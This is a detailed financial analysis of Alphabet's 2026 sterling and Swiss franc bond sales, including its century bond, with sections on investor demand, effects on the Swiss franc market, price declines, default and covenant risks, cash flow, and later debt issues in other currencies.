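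The pattern looks stronger for bond prices than for shares. Borrowers like to lock in low interest rates for as long as they can, and low rates mean high bond prices, so sales of very long bonds cluster when bond prices are near their peak. Austria, Oxford and Wellcome all fit this pattern, but Alphabet fits less well because it borrowed at about 6%, after rates had risen a long way.

Ralph may have had a point about spreads. GlobalCapital described them as at record lows or at levels last seen before the 2008 financial crisis, so investors were accepting very little extra yield for lending to companies. Alphabet's century bond yielded only about 0.7 percentage points more than a 30-year gilt, according to City AM. On a £1 million holding, that is about an extra £7,000 a year for taking the risk that one of the world's most valuable companies declines before 2126.

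An insurer could reasonably accept that bargain. It has to put its customers' money into long fixed-rate assets, it earns more from Alphabet than from the government, and it can spread the risk across many borrowers. Greg Venizelos, a strategist at the wealth manager St James's Place, told City AM that such bonds usually attract insurers and pension funds that want predictable income over very long periods. The same bond could be a bad idea for Ralph's fund, which can choose among bonds of every length and has no 40-year pension payments to match.

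Neither argument applies to a buyer who plans to sell the bond at a profit. A fund manager whose bonus depends on this year's results has little reason to worry about how the bond will fare decades from now. Gordon Kerr, a strategist at the rating agency KBRA, expected insurers and pension funds to be the main buyers, but pointed out that whoever decides to buy a century bond will probably have left by the time it is repaid. A banker quoted by GlobalCapital had been harsher about the buyers of Austria's bond, accusing them of chasing a quick price rise at the expense of long-term prudence.

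### How much of the £30 billion was real?

Inflated orders probably distorted the figure for the century bond most, since it was the most oversubscribed of the five tranches. In an extreme case, 50 investors who each want £20 million of the bond could each ask for £200 million, turning £1 billion of demand into a £10 billion order book. The banks would then give each investor a tenth of its order, which is the £20 million it wanted.

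But an investor that orders £200 million of bonds has to pay for all of them if the banks fill the whole order, so inflating an order is risky unless the sale is obviously popular. Real demand for the century bond was probably well above £1 billion and well below £9.5 billion, but the order book alone isn't enough to narrow the range much further.

The total also doesn't show how long investors meant to hold the bonds. Bloomberg reported that Alphabet's range of maturities suited buyers including asset managers, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, which may bid only to resell. Some reported totals also include orders from the banks running the sale, as those for Alphabet's Hong Kong and Singapore dollar bonds did in November, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). The published figures for the sterling sale don't separate such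 orders.

Banks sometimes publish a breakdown of who received a bond, by country and type of investor. One for Alphabet's sterling sale would settle much of this, but none appears to be public. Ashworth expected the banks to place most of the century bond with long-term holders and thought it would rarely trade. This was a well-informed guess based on usual practice, made before anyone outside the sale could know the result.

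The price in the first days of trading is better evidence, and it did not jump. If investors had really wanted another £8.5 billion of the century bond, those who missed out should have tried to buy it from holders, pushing the price up sharply. Venizelos called demand "solid rather than exceptional" and noted that the bond was not trading at a notable premium. By contrast, every tranche of the dollar sale had risen in price by the following day, according to Daley, even though the dollar order book was only about five times the size of the sale.

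The lack of a jump could also mean that the banks set the spread so well that buyers couldn't make an easy profit by reselling, which would be the ideal outcome for Alphabet. But if most of the century bonds went straight to insurers that never intended to sell, the price was based on only a few trades and would look much the same whether the banks had set the spread well or nobody was trying to buy.

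## How did the Swiss market take CHF 3.055 billion?

Alphabet's franc sale, like its sterling sale, grew during the day. The banks first offered at least CHF 2.45 billion, Gulf Times reported. They then raised the minimum to CHF 2.75 billion, according to Capital Brief's *Alphabet seeks to raise USD11b from additional bond sales*. Alphabet finally sold CHF 3.055 billion, a quarter more than the first figure. This beat the corporate record of CHF 3 billion, set by the Basel drug company Roche in 2022, by less than 2%, whereas Alphabet's sterling sale beat the old record in that currency by more than 80%.

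The sale's growth is weaker evidence of demand than it seems, because the announced size was a minimum. The order book and the change in spreads would be better evidence, but neither the Swiss nor the foreign press seems to have reported them for the franc bonds, and no one seems to have published a breakdown of the buyers.

Amazon's first franc sale, in May, suggests that banks in this market may use extra demand to sell more bonds rather than to push down the spread. Amazon's banks increased the sale several times, to CHF 2.82 billion, but priced every tranche near the middle of the range they had first suggested, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts* (2026). If Alphabet's banks did the same, the extra CHF 605 million roughly measures demand beyond the minimum, and Swiss buyers probably received a larger share of their orders than buyers of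 the century bond did.

### How the franc market differs from sterling

| | Sterling sale | Franc sale |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | £5.5 billion | CHF 3.055 billion |
| Share of a year's corporate bond sales | about 11% | about 12% |
| Share due in 15 years or more | 64% | 29% |
| Smallest holding | £100,000 | CHF 5,000 (ten-year notes) |
| Time from pricing to payment | 3 days | 3 weeks |

Alphabet's franc and sterling bond sales were almost the same size relative to their markets. Deutsche Bank thought companies could sell just over CHF 25 billion (about £24 billion) of franc bonds in 2026, which is roughly half the usual annual total in sterling.

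At the end of February, banks accounted for CHF 300 billion of the CHF 468 billion of corporate bonds listed on the Swiss exchange, and technology companies for less than CHF 10 billion, according to SIX. Those totals probably include bonds in other currencies. The fund manager Swisscanto told Morningstar that the corporate part of the Swiss Bond Index, which covers only franc bonds, had grown 45% in ten years to more than CHF 160 billion. Alphabet's bonds would make up nearly 2% of that, so a fund tracking that part of the index would need about CHF 19 million of them for every CHF 1 billion it manages.

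SIX's corporate figures leave out *Pfandbriefe*, the covered bonds that finance Swiss mortgages. Two central institutions sell these bonds and lend the money to banks, which pledge mortgages as security. Moody's gives the bonds its top rating. One of the two institutions raised CHF 1.86 billion in four tranches in July 2025, according to the Swiss news agency AWP. That sale was more than half the size of Alphabet's, but the product was much more familiar to Swiss investors.

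Foreign borrowers have been less dependable. The franc bond market shrank in the years before 2017, mainly because foreign borrowing declined, the Swiss National Bank reported in *Developments on the Swiss franc capital market and the SNB's monetary policy* (2017). A Credit Suisse banker told GlobalCapital that the end of negative interest rates in September 2022 increased investor demand and gave foreign borrowers more opportunities to exploit price differences. In January 2023, foreign borrowers accounted for more than 40% of new franc bonds, according to *Foreign issuers enrich Swiss bond market* (Salzmann and Radler, 2023). They still had 43% of new franc listings in the first two months of 2026, although the central bank's rate was back at zero.

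Insurers, pension funds and bond funds are the main buyers of franc bonds, but private investors and their banks seem to matter more than they do in London. In February 2026, franc bond trades on SIX's order book averaged about CHF 57,000, roughly half the smallest permitted holding of Alphabet's sterling notes. Trades arranged outside the order book averaged CHF 916,000. Order-book trades made up 63% of all transactions but only 10% of the value traded.

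Swiss investors don't trade bonds much after buying them. SIX recorded CHF 10.8 billion of trading in franc bonds that month, and Alphabet's CHF 3.055 billion sale equalled 28% of that. Trading in the most heavily traded bond on the order book totalled only CHF 15.6 million.

This makes it hard to raise cash for a large new bond by selling old corporate ones. Government bonds are easier to sell, and three of the five most traded bonds on the order book were Swiss government bonds. The long payment period also helped, because buyers had until 3 March to find the money.

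### Why would anyone lend to Alphabet at 0.4%?

The alternatives in francs paid even less. The Swiss financial site The Market put the ten-year government rate at 0.156% in early November 2025. The table includes two of the several bond tranches that one of the covered-bond institutions sold that month, with the yields AWP reported.

| Franc bond | Yield | Return per year on CHF 1 million |
|---|---|---|
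| Swiss government, 10 years (November 2025) | 0.156% | CHF 1,560 |
| Covered bond, 8.5 years (November 2025) | 0.572% | CHF 5,720 |
| Alphabet, 10 years (February 2026) | 1.2525% | CHF 12,525 |
| Covered bond, 25 years (November 2025) | 0.945% | CHF 9,450 |
| Alphabet, 25 years (February 2026) | 1.8675% | CHF 18,675 |

Alphabet paid about twice the interest rate of the covered bonds. Some of the difference probably reflects a rise in market rates between November and February, but most of it is a wider spread over the franc swap rate. The covered bonds paid 25 basis points more than that rate. In *The AI impact on investment grade, high yield, and Swiss bond markets* (2026), the Zurich fund manager Vontobel expected the ten-year swap rate to stay between 0.40% and 0.65%, which would put Alphabet's ten-year notes 60 to 85 basis points above it.

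Alphabet's dollar bonds had much higher coupons, but they would have exposed Swiss investors to exchange-rate risk. The dollar fell 13% against the franc in 2025, so a Swiss holder of a bond that paid 4.8% in dollars would have lost about 9% that year, even if the bond's dollar price had not changed. A one-year currency forward would remove that risk, but also most of the extra income, because its price includes the gap of about 3.6 percentage points between dollar and franc interest rates.

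| Dollar notes due | Dollar coupon | Return in francs after a one-year hedge | Closest franc notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3.700% | about 0.13% | 0.4270% (2029) |
| 2036 | 4.800% | about 1.21% | 1.2525% (2036) |
| 2056 | 5.650% | about 2.06% | 1.8675% (2051) |

These estimates treat the dollar coupon as the yield, adjust it for half-yearly payments and assume the bond's price doesn't change. They leave out the bank's fee and the cross-currency basis, which usually makes this hedge slightly more expensive for Swiss investors.

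On these figures, the three-year franc notes paid more than the hedged dollar ones, and the ten-year notes paid about the same. The longest dollar notes paid about 0.2 percentage points more, but they run five years longer. A Swiss pension fund gave up very little yield by choosing francs, and it didn't have to renew a hedge every year. That could change if dollar interest rates fell, because renewing the hedge would cost less and Alphabet's existing dollar bonds would become more attractive.

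Alphabet's franc bonds also offered investors variety, as its sterling bonds did for insurers in London. The volume of public-sector franc bonds had fallen over the decade to 2017, and banks issued most corporate bonds.

### The other foreign borrowers

Thermo Fisher, Caterpillar and Danaher had all borrowed in francs in 2025. Danaher, an American maker of laboratory and medical equipment, raised CHF 1.25 billion in five tranches that October, according to Swissinfo. Four months later, Alphabet raised almost two and a half times as much, also in five tranches.

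Air Liquide, the French industrial gas company, planned to price its first franc bonds on 24 February, two weeks after Alphabet. The three tranches were due in 2031, 2034 and 2038. Investors hadn't yet paid for Alphabet's bonds by then, so Air Liquide evidently did not expect the earlier sale to have used up their money.

In June the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk sold its first franc bonds, raising at least a billion francs, according to finews.ch's *Primärmarkt im Juni* (2026), subtitled "Pharma instead of hyperscalers". The governments of Slovakia and Poland also sold large franc bonds in the first five months of the year, and Chile borrowed in francs for the first time in September.

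By then, US long-term government yields had reached their highest level in more than two decades, according to *Global Bond Sell-Off Spreads* (2026), while Swiss yields remained far lower. finews.ch's *Primärmarkt im September* (2026) attributed the arrival of more foreign borrowers to turmoil in other markets and the relative stability of the Swiss one. Even a borrower that swaps its francs into another currency may value a market where it can complete a sale.

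### Did Alphabet make borrowing dearer for the Swiss?

Alphabet's deal probably made borrowing slightly more expensive for other companies in the Swiss franc market. Vontobel reported that it temporarily widened spreads on A-rated franc bonds by 5 to 10 basis points. For a Swiss company selling CHF 200 million of bonds when spreads were widest, that would add CHF 100,000 to CHF 200,000 a year in interest. A company that could wait might have avoided the extra cost.

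The effect on government bonds was larger. Investors sold them to pay for a significant part of Alphabet's deal, and the ten-year government yield rose by about 15 basis points relative to the swap rate. Vontobel regarded this as a return to normal, because government bonds had become unusually expensive. AWP's figures from November are consistent with that view, as they imply a government yield about 25 basis points below the swap rate at 8.5 years. A rise of 15 points would have closed more than half of such a gap.

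This is one fund manager's account, and Alphabet's sale was not the only thing affecting credit markets. Investors were also worried that AI would damage software companies, and Vontobel noted that spreads on riskier American technology bonds had widened sharply since January. Those worries may explain part of the rise in Swiss corporate spreads, but they don't explain the selling of Swiss government bonds very well, since frightened investors usually buy government bonds. The need to pay for Alphabet's bonds is a more convincing explanation for that selling.

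The sale doesn't seem to have made the next borrowers pay much more. According to Vontobel, many new franc bonds still yielded the same as the borrower's existing bonds, or less. If CHF 3 billion had been hard for the market to absorb, investors would normally have demanded extra yield on the next deal.

Companies had sold CHF 5.5 billion of franc bonds in 2026 by 24 February, about 40% more than at the 2025 pace, which implies a comparison figure of about CHF 3.9 billion. Alphabet accounted for more than half of the 2026 total. Without it, companies would have sold CHF 2.4 billion, nearly 40% below the 2025 pace. Corporate issuance had started the year slowly, and six of the eight weeks came before Alphabet's sale, so the shortfall doesn't show that Alphabet kept other companies away.

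SIX's figures cover a wider range of bonds, including bank, government and covered bonds. New domestic franc listings more than doubled in the first two months of 2026, to CHF 10.3 billion, while foreign listings fell 37%, to CHF 7.8 billion. Together they rose only 6%. These figures show no sign that large foreign deals kept Swiss borrowers out of the market, although many of the bonds listed in February were probably priced before Alphabet's.

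A wider bond spread would barely have affected most Swiss companies, because bank loans were still their most important source of outside finance when the Swiss National Bank examined the market in 2017.

### Did the forecast of CHF 25 billion hold?

Christian Spahn, who runs Deutsche Bank's franc bond sales, told Swissinfo in February that there was "a realistic chance" of more than CHF 25 billion of corporate bond sales in 2026. He expected the pace to slow over the following quarters and foreign companies to account for much of the total.

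To meet the forecast, companies had to sell another CHF 19.5 billion of bonds in ten months, or nearly CHF 2 billion a month. Excluding Alphabet, they had been selling only about CHF 1.3 billion a month, so meeting it depended on more very large deals. Amazon and Novo Nordisk sold at least CHF 3.8 billion between them, leaving about CHF 1.6 billion a month for other companies.

Sales of new franc bonds also sped up when Spahn had expected them to slow. May was the busiest month since March 2009, according to SIX's (2026) interview with Stefan Bosshard, who works on new listings at the exchange. finews.ch's *Primärmarkt im Oktober* (2026) reported that 2026 was already the biggest year on record for franc issuance by early November.

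So the forecast probably held, but the record doesn't prove it, because the record covers all borrowers, including banks, governments and covered-bond institutions, while Spahn's figure covered only companies. No corporate total for the year to date seems to be public. Corporate sales with known amounts total only about CHF 9.3 billion, which includes the CHF 5.5 billion sold by late February and the Amazon and Novo Nordisk deals.

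A busy October for domestic borrowers took the year's total to the record, so foreign technology companies were not solely responsible for it. The headline of Rychlewska (2026), *Franken-Anleihenmarkt boomt dank US-Techkonzernen*, credits the boom to American technology groups, but Alphabet and Amazon borrowed only about CHF 6 billion in the first half of the year, a third of the CHF 18.1 billion that all borrowers listed in January and February alone.

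Issuance slowed in November as spreads widened, according to finews.ch's *Primärmarkt im November* (2026). Borrowers held back, as did investors who had bought heavily earlier in the year. The banks were already preparing for January, when the Swiss market traditionally gets many new bonds. Carlo De Luca of Gamma Capital Markets had warned in Morningstar that continued borrowing for AI could widen spreads and crowd out other European companies. The slowdown fits that warning, but it came nine months after Alphabet's sale, and no direct evidence links the two.

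## How have the bonds fared, and what risks do their holders carry?

Alphabet's century bond fell below £90 per £100 of face value for the first time on 23 July 2026, when it was quoted at £89.978, according to *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成，超大规模云服务商债券信用利差走阔* on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. Buyers had paid just under £100 in February. Most of the loss came from a rise in gilt yields, which hurt all holders of long sterling bonds. Perhaps three-tenths came from investors wanting a wider spread to lend to Alphabet.

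Holders face interest-rate risk because a general rise in yields makes any fixed coupon less attractive. They also face credit risk, the chance that Alphabet fails to pay or that investors come to think this more likely. An investor who never has to sell can mostly ignore rising yields, since they don't change what Alphabet pays, but would still lose payments in a default.

### Is 100 years much riskier than 32?

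The century bond yielded about 6.14% at the sale. At that yield, the £100 that Alphabet will repay in 2126 is worth very little today:

£100 ÷ 1.0614¹⁰⁰ ≈ £0.26

The coupons account for the other £99.50 or so of the price.

For a bond that pays once a year and trades close to face value, duration is

D ≈ (1 − vⁿ) ÷ y, where v = 1 ÷ (1 + y)

Here y is the yield, n is the number of years to maturity, and vⁿ is the value today of £1 due at maturity. For the century bond, vⁿ is only 0.0026, so the duration is about 16.2. For the 2058 notes, vⁿ is 0.16 and the duration is about 14.3. Extending the century bond's maturity would barely raise its duration, because duration at this yield can't exceed 1 ÷ y, or about 16.3, even for a bond that Alphabet never had to repay.

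Duration is accurate only for small changes in yield, so the table shows the full calculation for larger ones, starting from the yields at the sale.

| Notes | Duration | Yield falls 1 point | Yield rises 1 point | Yield rises 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling, 2029 | 2.8 | +2.8% | −2.7% | −5.3% |
| Sterling, 2041 | 10.0 | +10.7% | −9.4% | −17.7% |
| Sterling, 2058 | 14.3 | +16.0% | −12.8% | −23.2% |
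| Sterling, 2126 | 16.2 | +19.3% | −14.0% | −24.6% |
| Francs, 2051 | 19.8 | +22.4% | −17.7% | −31.7% |

The century bond loses only 1.2 percentage points more than the 2058 notes if yields rise by a percentage point, but gains 3.3 points more if they fall by the same amount. Traders call this lopsidedness convexity, and it increases with maturity. Investors value it, which is one reason they accept lower yields on some of the longest gilts.

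Among Alphabet's ten bonds, the 25-year franc note is the most sensitive to changes in yields. Its coupon is so low that the final repayment makes up 63% of its value, so its holders wait longer for their money, on average, than holders of the century bond. However, Swiss yields usually move less than British ones, so a one-point rise would be much more unusual in Switzerland than in Britain.

### How the price fell to £90

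A price of £89.978 implies a yield of about 6.8%, up about two-thirds of a percentage point since the sale. 钛媒体 reported that the bond's spread had reached a high of 139.8 basis points, which is about 20 more than in February. If the spread was still near that high on 23 July, its widening would explain about 0.2 points of the rise in yield, and higher gilt yields would explain most of the rest. Higher gilt yields would then have lowered the price by about £7 and the wider spread by about £3.

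This split depends on the benchmark for the July spread, which 钛媒体 describes only as a risk-free rate. In February the bond yielded 120 basis points more than the gilt due in 2073 but only about 70 more than a 30-year gilt. If the July spread was over a 30-year gilt, it had doubled, and the extra 70 points would account for the entire rise in the bond's yield. That would mean gilt yields had been flat since February, which they clearly had not. The benchmark was therefore more likely the 2073 gilt or something close to it.

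Lyon links the rise in gilt yields to the Iran war, which began with American strikes in late February, about two weeks after Alphabet's sale. Investors began to expect more inflation, which makes a fixed coupon worth less. Yields rose in most rich countries, but Britain was especially exposed because it imports much of its energy and has high electricity prices.

Lyon put the century bond's loss at just over 7%, although its price had fallen by almost 10%. The two figures are consistent if Lyon's includes interest. By 23 July each £100 of the bond had earned about £2.69 in interest, which reduces the loss from £9.78 to about £7.10.

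Lana Vaselova of Cbonds, a bond-data company, was not very surprised by the fall because, she said, a 100-year bond is extremely sensitive to interest rates. She added that this sensitivity had attracted buyers when yields looked likely to drop (Colliander, 2026, *Alphabets 100-årsobligation har problem redan efter fem månader*). "Extremely" seems too strong for a bond that is only slightly more sensitive than the 2058 notes.

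Vaselova also noted that nearly all technology companies' debt had lost value in 2026, and took this as a sign that investors had become more sceptical about AI plans. Falling prices are weak evidence for that, because nearly all fixed-rate bonds lose value when government yields rise. Spreads are better evidence, and they did widen. Michael Teig, a credit strategist at the Italian bank UniCredit, wrote on 23 July that wider hyperscaler spreads had revived the debate about whether these companies' business models could support such heavy capital expenditure.

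If the yields on Alphabet's other sterling notes rose by as much as the century bond's, the price of the 2058 notes fell by about 9%, the 2041 notes by about 6% and the 2029 notes by less than 2%. These are rough estimates, since yields rarely move by the same amount at every maturity.

### Waiting for the price to recover

The main difference between the century bond and the others is how long its price would take to recover if yields didn't fall. A bond's price moves towards face value as repayment approaches. Holders of the 2029 notes will get all their money back in less than three years, whatever happens to gilts, as long as Alphabet can pay. If the century bond goes on yielding 6.8%, its price will still be only about £90.30 in 2076, so anyone who hopes to sell it for £100 before then needs yields to fall.

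Pension schemes and insurers have probably lost less than the price suggests, because the rise in gilt yields also cut the present cost of the pensions they have to pay. At least for a scheme that uses gilt yields to value its pension promises, this gain offsets the £7 lost to higher gilt yields, but not the £3 lost to the wider spread.

A large holder might not have been able to sell at £89.978. Alphabet's accounts for June show all five sterling notes listed on Nasdaq, but a listing doesn't guarantee buyers. In the sales document, Alphabet warned that an active market might never develop and that it could end the listing at any time. It added that lenders might be reluctant to accept the notes as collateral, which could make it harder for a fund to raise cash without selling them.

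Had Alphabet waited until July to borrow the £1 billion, it would have paid about £6.7 million more in interest each year.

### How likely does a default have to be?

When Alphabet sold the bonds, S&P rated it AA+ and Moody's rated it Aa2, the third-highest grade on Moody's scale. Companies with ratings like these very rarely default within a decade, but the ratings are little help in judging the risk of default by 2126. Nuwan Goonetilleke, head of capital markets at the British insurer Phoenix Group, told City AM that a century was far beyond "any realistic forecasting horizon".

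A borrower can lose a high rating quickly. The Dutch bank Rabobank had the top rating when it sold a 100-year dollar bond in 2010, according to GlobalCapital, but S&P downgraded it the following year. Rabobank didn't default, but a downgrade usually lowers a bond's price because investors want a wider spread. If Alphabet's spread widened by another half a percentage point, the century bond would lose about 7% of its July value.

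The original spread of 1.2 percentage points over the 2073 gilt compensates bondholders for roughly a 2% chance of default each year. This estimate uses the common assumption that they would recover 40% of their money in a default, and so lose 60% (1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2). The 0.7-point spread over the 30-year gilt covers a chance of about 1.2% a year.

Even with a 1.2% chance of default each year, Alphabet would have only about a 30% chance of reaching 2126 without defaulting. So the century bond could be a reasonable investment even for someone who expects Alphabet to fail eventually, as long as failure is unlikely in the next few decades. The calculation leaves out the extra return investors want for owning a bond that is hard to sell, so the real compensation for default is smaller.

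### What the contract lets Alphabet do

The contract gives bondholders little protection if Alphabet becomes riskier. According to the sales document, Alphabet doesn't have to limit its debt or maintain a minimum level of cash, profit or net worth. It may buy back shares and pay dividends freely, even while its finances worsen.

The sterling notes also allow Alphabet to pledge assets to new lenders. The notes are unsecured, so in a bankruptcy those lenders would have first claim on the pledged assets, and the noteholders would share what was left with other creditors. The parent company had no secured debt at the end of 2025.

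Bondholders also face a risk because only the parent company, Alphabet Inc., owes them the money. Its subsidiaries, above all Google, run most of the business and have not guaranteed the notes. If a subsidiary fails, its creditors have first claim on its assets, and the parent's bondholders can get only what remains.

Suppose the subsidiaries have assets worth $100 and owe $60, while the parent owes its bondholders $50 and has no assets besides the subsidiaries. The subsidiaries' creditors receive their full $60. That leaves $40 for the bondholders, or 80 cents for each dollar they are owed. If all the creditors ranked equally, each would get about 91 cents on the dollar.

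In February, Alphabet's subsidiaries had few lenders who would be paid before the bondholders. At the end of 2025 they had no long-term debt and about $2.5 billion of finance leases, which work much like loans. But the sales document also warned about the $58.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun. The subsidiaries' trade creditors, such as suppliers waiting for payment, would also rank ahead of the bondholders.

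Holders also cannot demand repayment if someone else takes control of Alphabet. Many companies with good credit ratings promise to buy back their bonds at slightly more than face value if a takeover pushes their rating down to junk. Without that promise, an acquirer could load Alphabet with debt and leave bondholders with a much riskier borrower.

This is unlikely to happen soon. Alphabet would be very expensive to buy, and the holders of its Class B shares, mainly its founders, can block a hostile bid. In July 2026 there were 835 million Class B shares with ten votes each and 5,868 million Class A shares with one vote each, so Class B had about 59% of the votes. Holders of the 2029 notes can reasonably rely on this protection, but holders of the notes due in 2126 can't count on it for the full term, because the founders will have died by then.

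Investors often accept weak contractual protection from strong companies because they don't expect to need it. They rely more on that expectation when the bond is longer.

### Less cash from the business

Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital expenditure, turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, at −$5.9 billion, and was worse in the third. Alphabet also raised its forecast for capital expenditure in the second quarter (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*).

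| Billions of dollars | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 84.9 | 42.3 |
| Capital expenditure | 80.6 | 51.4 |
| Free cash flow | 4.3 | −9.1 |

Alphabet's operating profit was still rising. It grew 30% from a year earlier, to $40.6 billion in the third quarter, Rijo reported. Cloud revenue doubled to about $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

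Cash from operations fell by 13%, largely because Alphabet had money tied up in items such as unpaid customer bills and unsold goods. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. Alphabet has started selling complete computer systems built around its own AI chips, and these may explain part of the increase. If so, Alphabet should recover some of the cash as customers pay for them.

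The spending is also still growing. Alphabet had to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its full-year forecast of $195 billion to $205 billion. If operations brought in $42 billion, as they did in the third quarter, free cash flow would be between −$21 billion and −$31 billion.

In October Alphabet expected its capital expenditure to exceed $300 billion in 2027, according to 凤凰AI研究院 (2026), in *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧*, on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Its operating cash flow was about $180 billion in the year to September 2026, and grew by 13% in the first nine months of 2026. If it keeps growing at that rate, it would still fall about $100 billion short of that expenditure. The shares fell by more than 10% after the third-quarter results, partly because free cash flow was more negative than the −$2.7 billion analysts had expected.

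### Promises that are not yet debt

Alphabet has also committed to large payments that don't count as debt. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, lists $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not started by the end of September. That is more than twice the figure for nine months earlier in the warning to buyers of the sterling notes. The landlords would rank ahead of the bondholders on any of these leases that subsidiaries signed.

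Purchase commitments came to $924.4 billion, for things like chips, servers, electricity and video rights. The total at the end of 2025 was $149.1 billion, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of contract. The payments extend past 2031. Many of them overlap with planned capital expenditure, but the commitments leave the company much less freedom to cut that spending if demand for AI is weak.

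Alphabet had also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar backing for other companies' data centres and power equipment. If the tenant of one of these data centres can't pay its bills, Alphabet may have to pay them. Alphabet will probably never have to pay most of the $98.5 billion, because that would require many tenants to fail at once.

The guarantees would cost Alphabet most when it was least able to pay, because many of the tenants are likely to fail only if demand for AI computing collapses, which would also hurt Alphabet's own cloud business. Cloud customers had signed contracts for $567.7 billion of future revenue, more than twice the figure at the end of 2025, and some might then be unable to honour them.

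### A bigger cushion, partly made of shares

However, Alphabet held $242.5 billion in cash and securities on 30 June and owed $98.2 billion in long-term debt, according to its accounts. The difference was $144 billion, up from about $80 billion at the end of 2025. By this measure, bondholders were safer in June than when they bought the bonds.

But much of the improvement came from investments that could fall in value. Alphabet's marketable securities rose by $90.4 billion in six months, but it spent only $9.8 billion more buying them than it received from sales and repayments. Most of the other $80.6 billion must have come from rising share prices and from stakes in private companies that became publicly tradable. Without that $80.6 billion, the $144 billion would be about $64 billion, less than at the end of 2025.

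The same gains inflated Alphabet's net income to $174.8 billion in the first half of the year, more than twice its operating profit of $80.5 billion. In the third quarter it lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, and net income fell to $26.5 billion. Operating profit, which excludes these gains and losses, is the better measure of its ability to pay interest.

Measured by how well its operating profit covers its interest, Alphabet is a very safe borrower for now. Its debt had reached roughly $125 billion by September. At an average rate of 4.5%, the interest would be about $5.6 billion a year, and Alphabet made more than 20 times that in operating profit in the first nine months of 2026.

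The share sales also protect bondholders, because shareholders lose their money first. Alphabet had raised about $62 billion from the sales by the end of September, including $19.1 billion from preferred shares that pay a 6.25% dividend and later convert into ordinary shares. The preferred shares also rank behind the bonds in a bankruptcy. Alphabet also stopped buying back its own shares. It had spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025.

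Alphabet could reverse that decision without asking its bondholders, and a lower share price makes new shares a more expensive way to raise money. It could borrow more instead, but that had become more expensive too. Alphabet paid higher yields on $25 billion of dollar bonds in August, according to *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (Dina, 2026).

### If several AI borrowers get into trouble

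The Bank of England had warned about AI debt two months before the sterling sale. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, it cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, and that about half the money would come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. A sharp fall in AI share prices could then cause losses for lenders as well as shareholders.

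The warning concerned the whole financial system, but it also applies to pension funds and insurers that hold several hyperscalers' bonds. Limits on how much they can invest in each company don't protect them well against a problem that affects the industry. A fund that can put up to 2% of its money into any one company could have 10% in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together.

If all of those bonds had a duration of 14, like Alphabet's 2058 notes, and their spreads widened by one percentage point, they would lose about 13% of their value and the fund would lose about 1.3%. If gilt yields rose by one point instead, and the rest of the fund was in gilts of similar duration, the whole fund would lose about 13%. A pension scheme could offset most of the loss from higher gilt yields with the lower cost of its pensions, but it would have to absorb the smaller loss from wider spreads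 on the technology bonds.

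## Did Alphabet do it again, and did other technology companies follow?

Alphabet sold bonds nine more times between May and November 2026, and only one of those sales was in US dollars. It does not appear to have sold any more in sterling or Swiss francs. Amazon borrowed in both currencies, and its sales in euros and Canadian dollars were larger than any of Alphabet's.

| Month | Amount | Due | Coupon or yield | Orders |
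|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | €9 billion | 2030 to 2063 | 3.200% to 4.800% | – |
| May | C$8.5 billion | 2031 to 2056 | 3.650% to 5.000% | – |
| May | ¥576.5 billion | 2029 to 2066 | 1.965% to 4.599% | – |
| August | $25 billion | 2028 to 2066 | 4.500% to 6.500% | about $115 billion |
| August | A$5.5 billion | 2029 to 2046 | up to 6.90% | more than A$18 billion |
| November | €6 billion | in 2 to 19 years | – | more than €17 billion |
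| November | HK$8 billion or more | 2028 to 2036 | 4.35% to 5.20% | more than HK$24 billion |
| November | S$1.5 billion or more | 2028 to 2056 | 2.50% to 3.80% | more than S$2.5 billion |
| November | C$6 billion | – | – | – |

The Hong Kong and Singapore amounts are the minimum sizes Alphabet was considering the day before the sale, according to AsiaOne. BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026) reported that the last sale in the table took place on 19 November, in four tranches.

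Alphabet's totals for two of the May sales differ from the sums of their tranches. Alphabet (2026) put the Canadian sale at C$9.5 billion, but the four tranches in Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026) add up to C$8.5 billion. The same Alphabet filing put the yen sale at ¥576.9 billion, but the seven tranches it lists add up to ¥576.5 billion.

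### More than half outside dollars

EconoTimes reported that Alphabet issued $45 billion of dollar notes and $35.8 billion in other currencies in the first nine months of 2026. About 44% of its new debt was therefore not in dollars, up from about two-fifths in 2025. The four November sales raised at least another $13 billion, all in other currencies, which takes the share for the year to about 52%.

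Alphabet raises much less in the newer currencies, though. It raised $11.5 billion in sterling and francs in February, $3.9 billion in Australian dollars in August, and perhaps little more than $2 billion in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars combined. It would take about eleven such pairs of Hong Kong and Singapore sales to replace the August US dollar sale. Alphabet's second sales of the year in euros and Canadian dollars were also each about a third smaller than its first. Alphabet chose these sizes, so they don't prove that the markets were filling up.

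Alphabet's Australian dollar notes pay 6.25% over ten years and 6.90% over twenty, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026). The US dollar notes it had sold two weeks earlier pay less, at 5.45% and 6.25%, so low coupons can't explain the choice of currencies. Alphabet earns Australian dollars, so the debt offsets some of its currency risk.

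Different currencies also suit different maturities. Only 9% of the yen bonds run for 15 years or more, compared with 64% of the sterling bonds and 29% of the franc bonds. Swissinfo (2026) reported during the yen sale that it was due to have eight tranches, but Alphabet sold seven.

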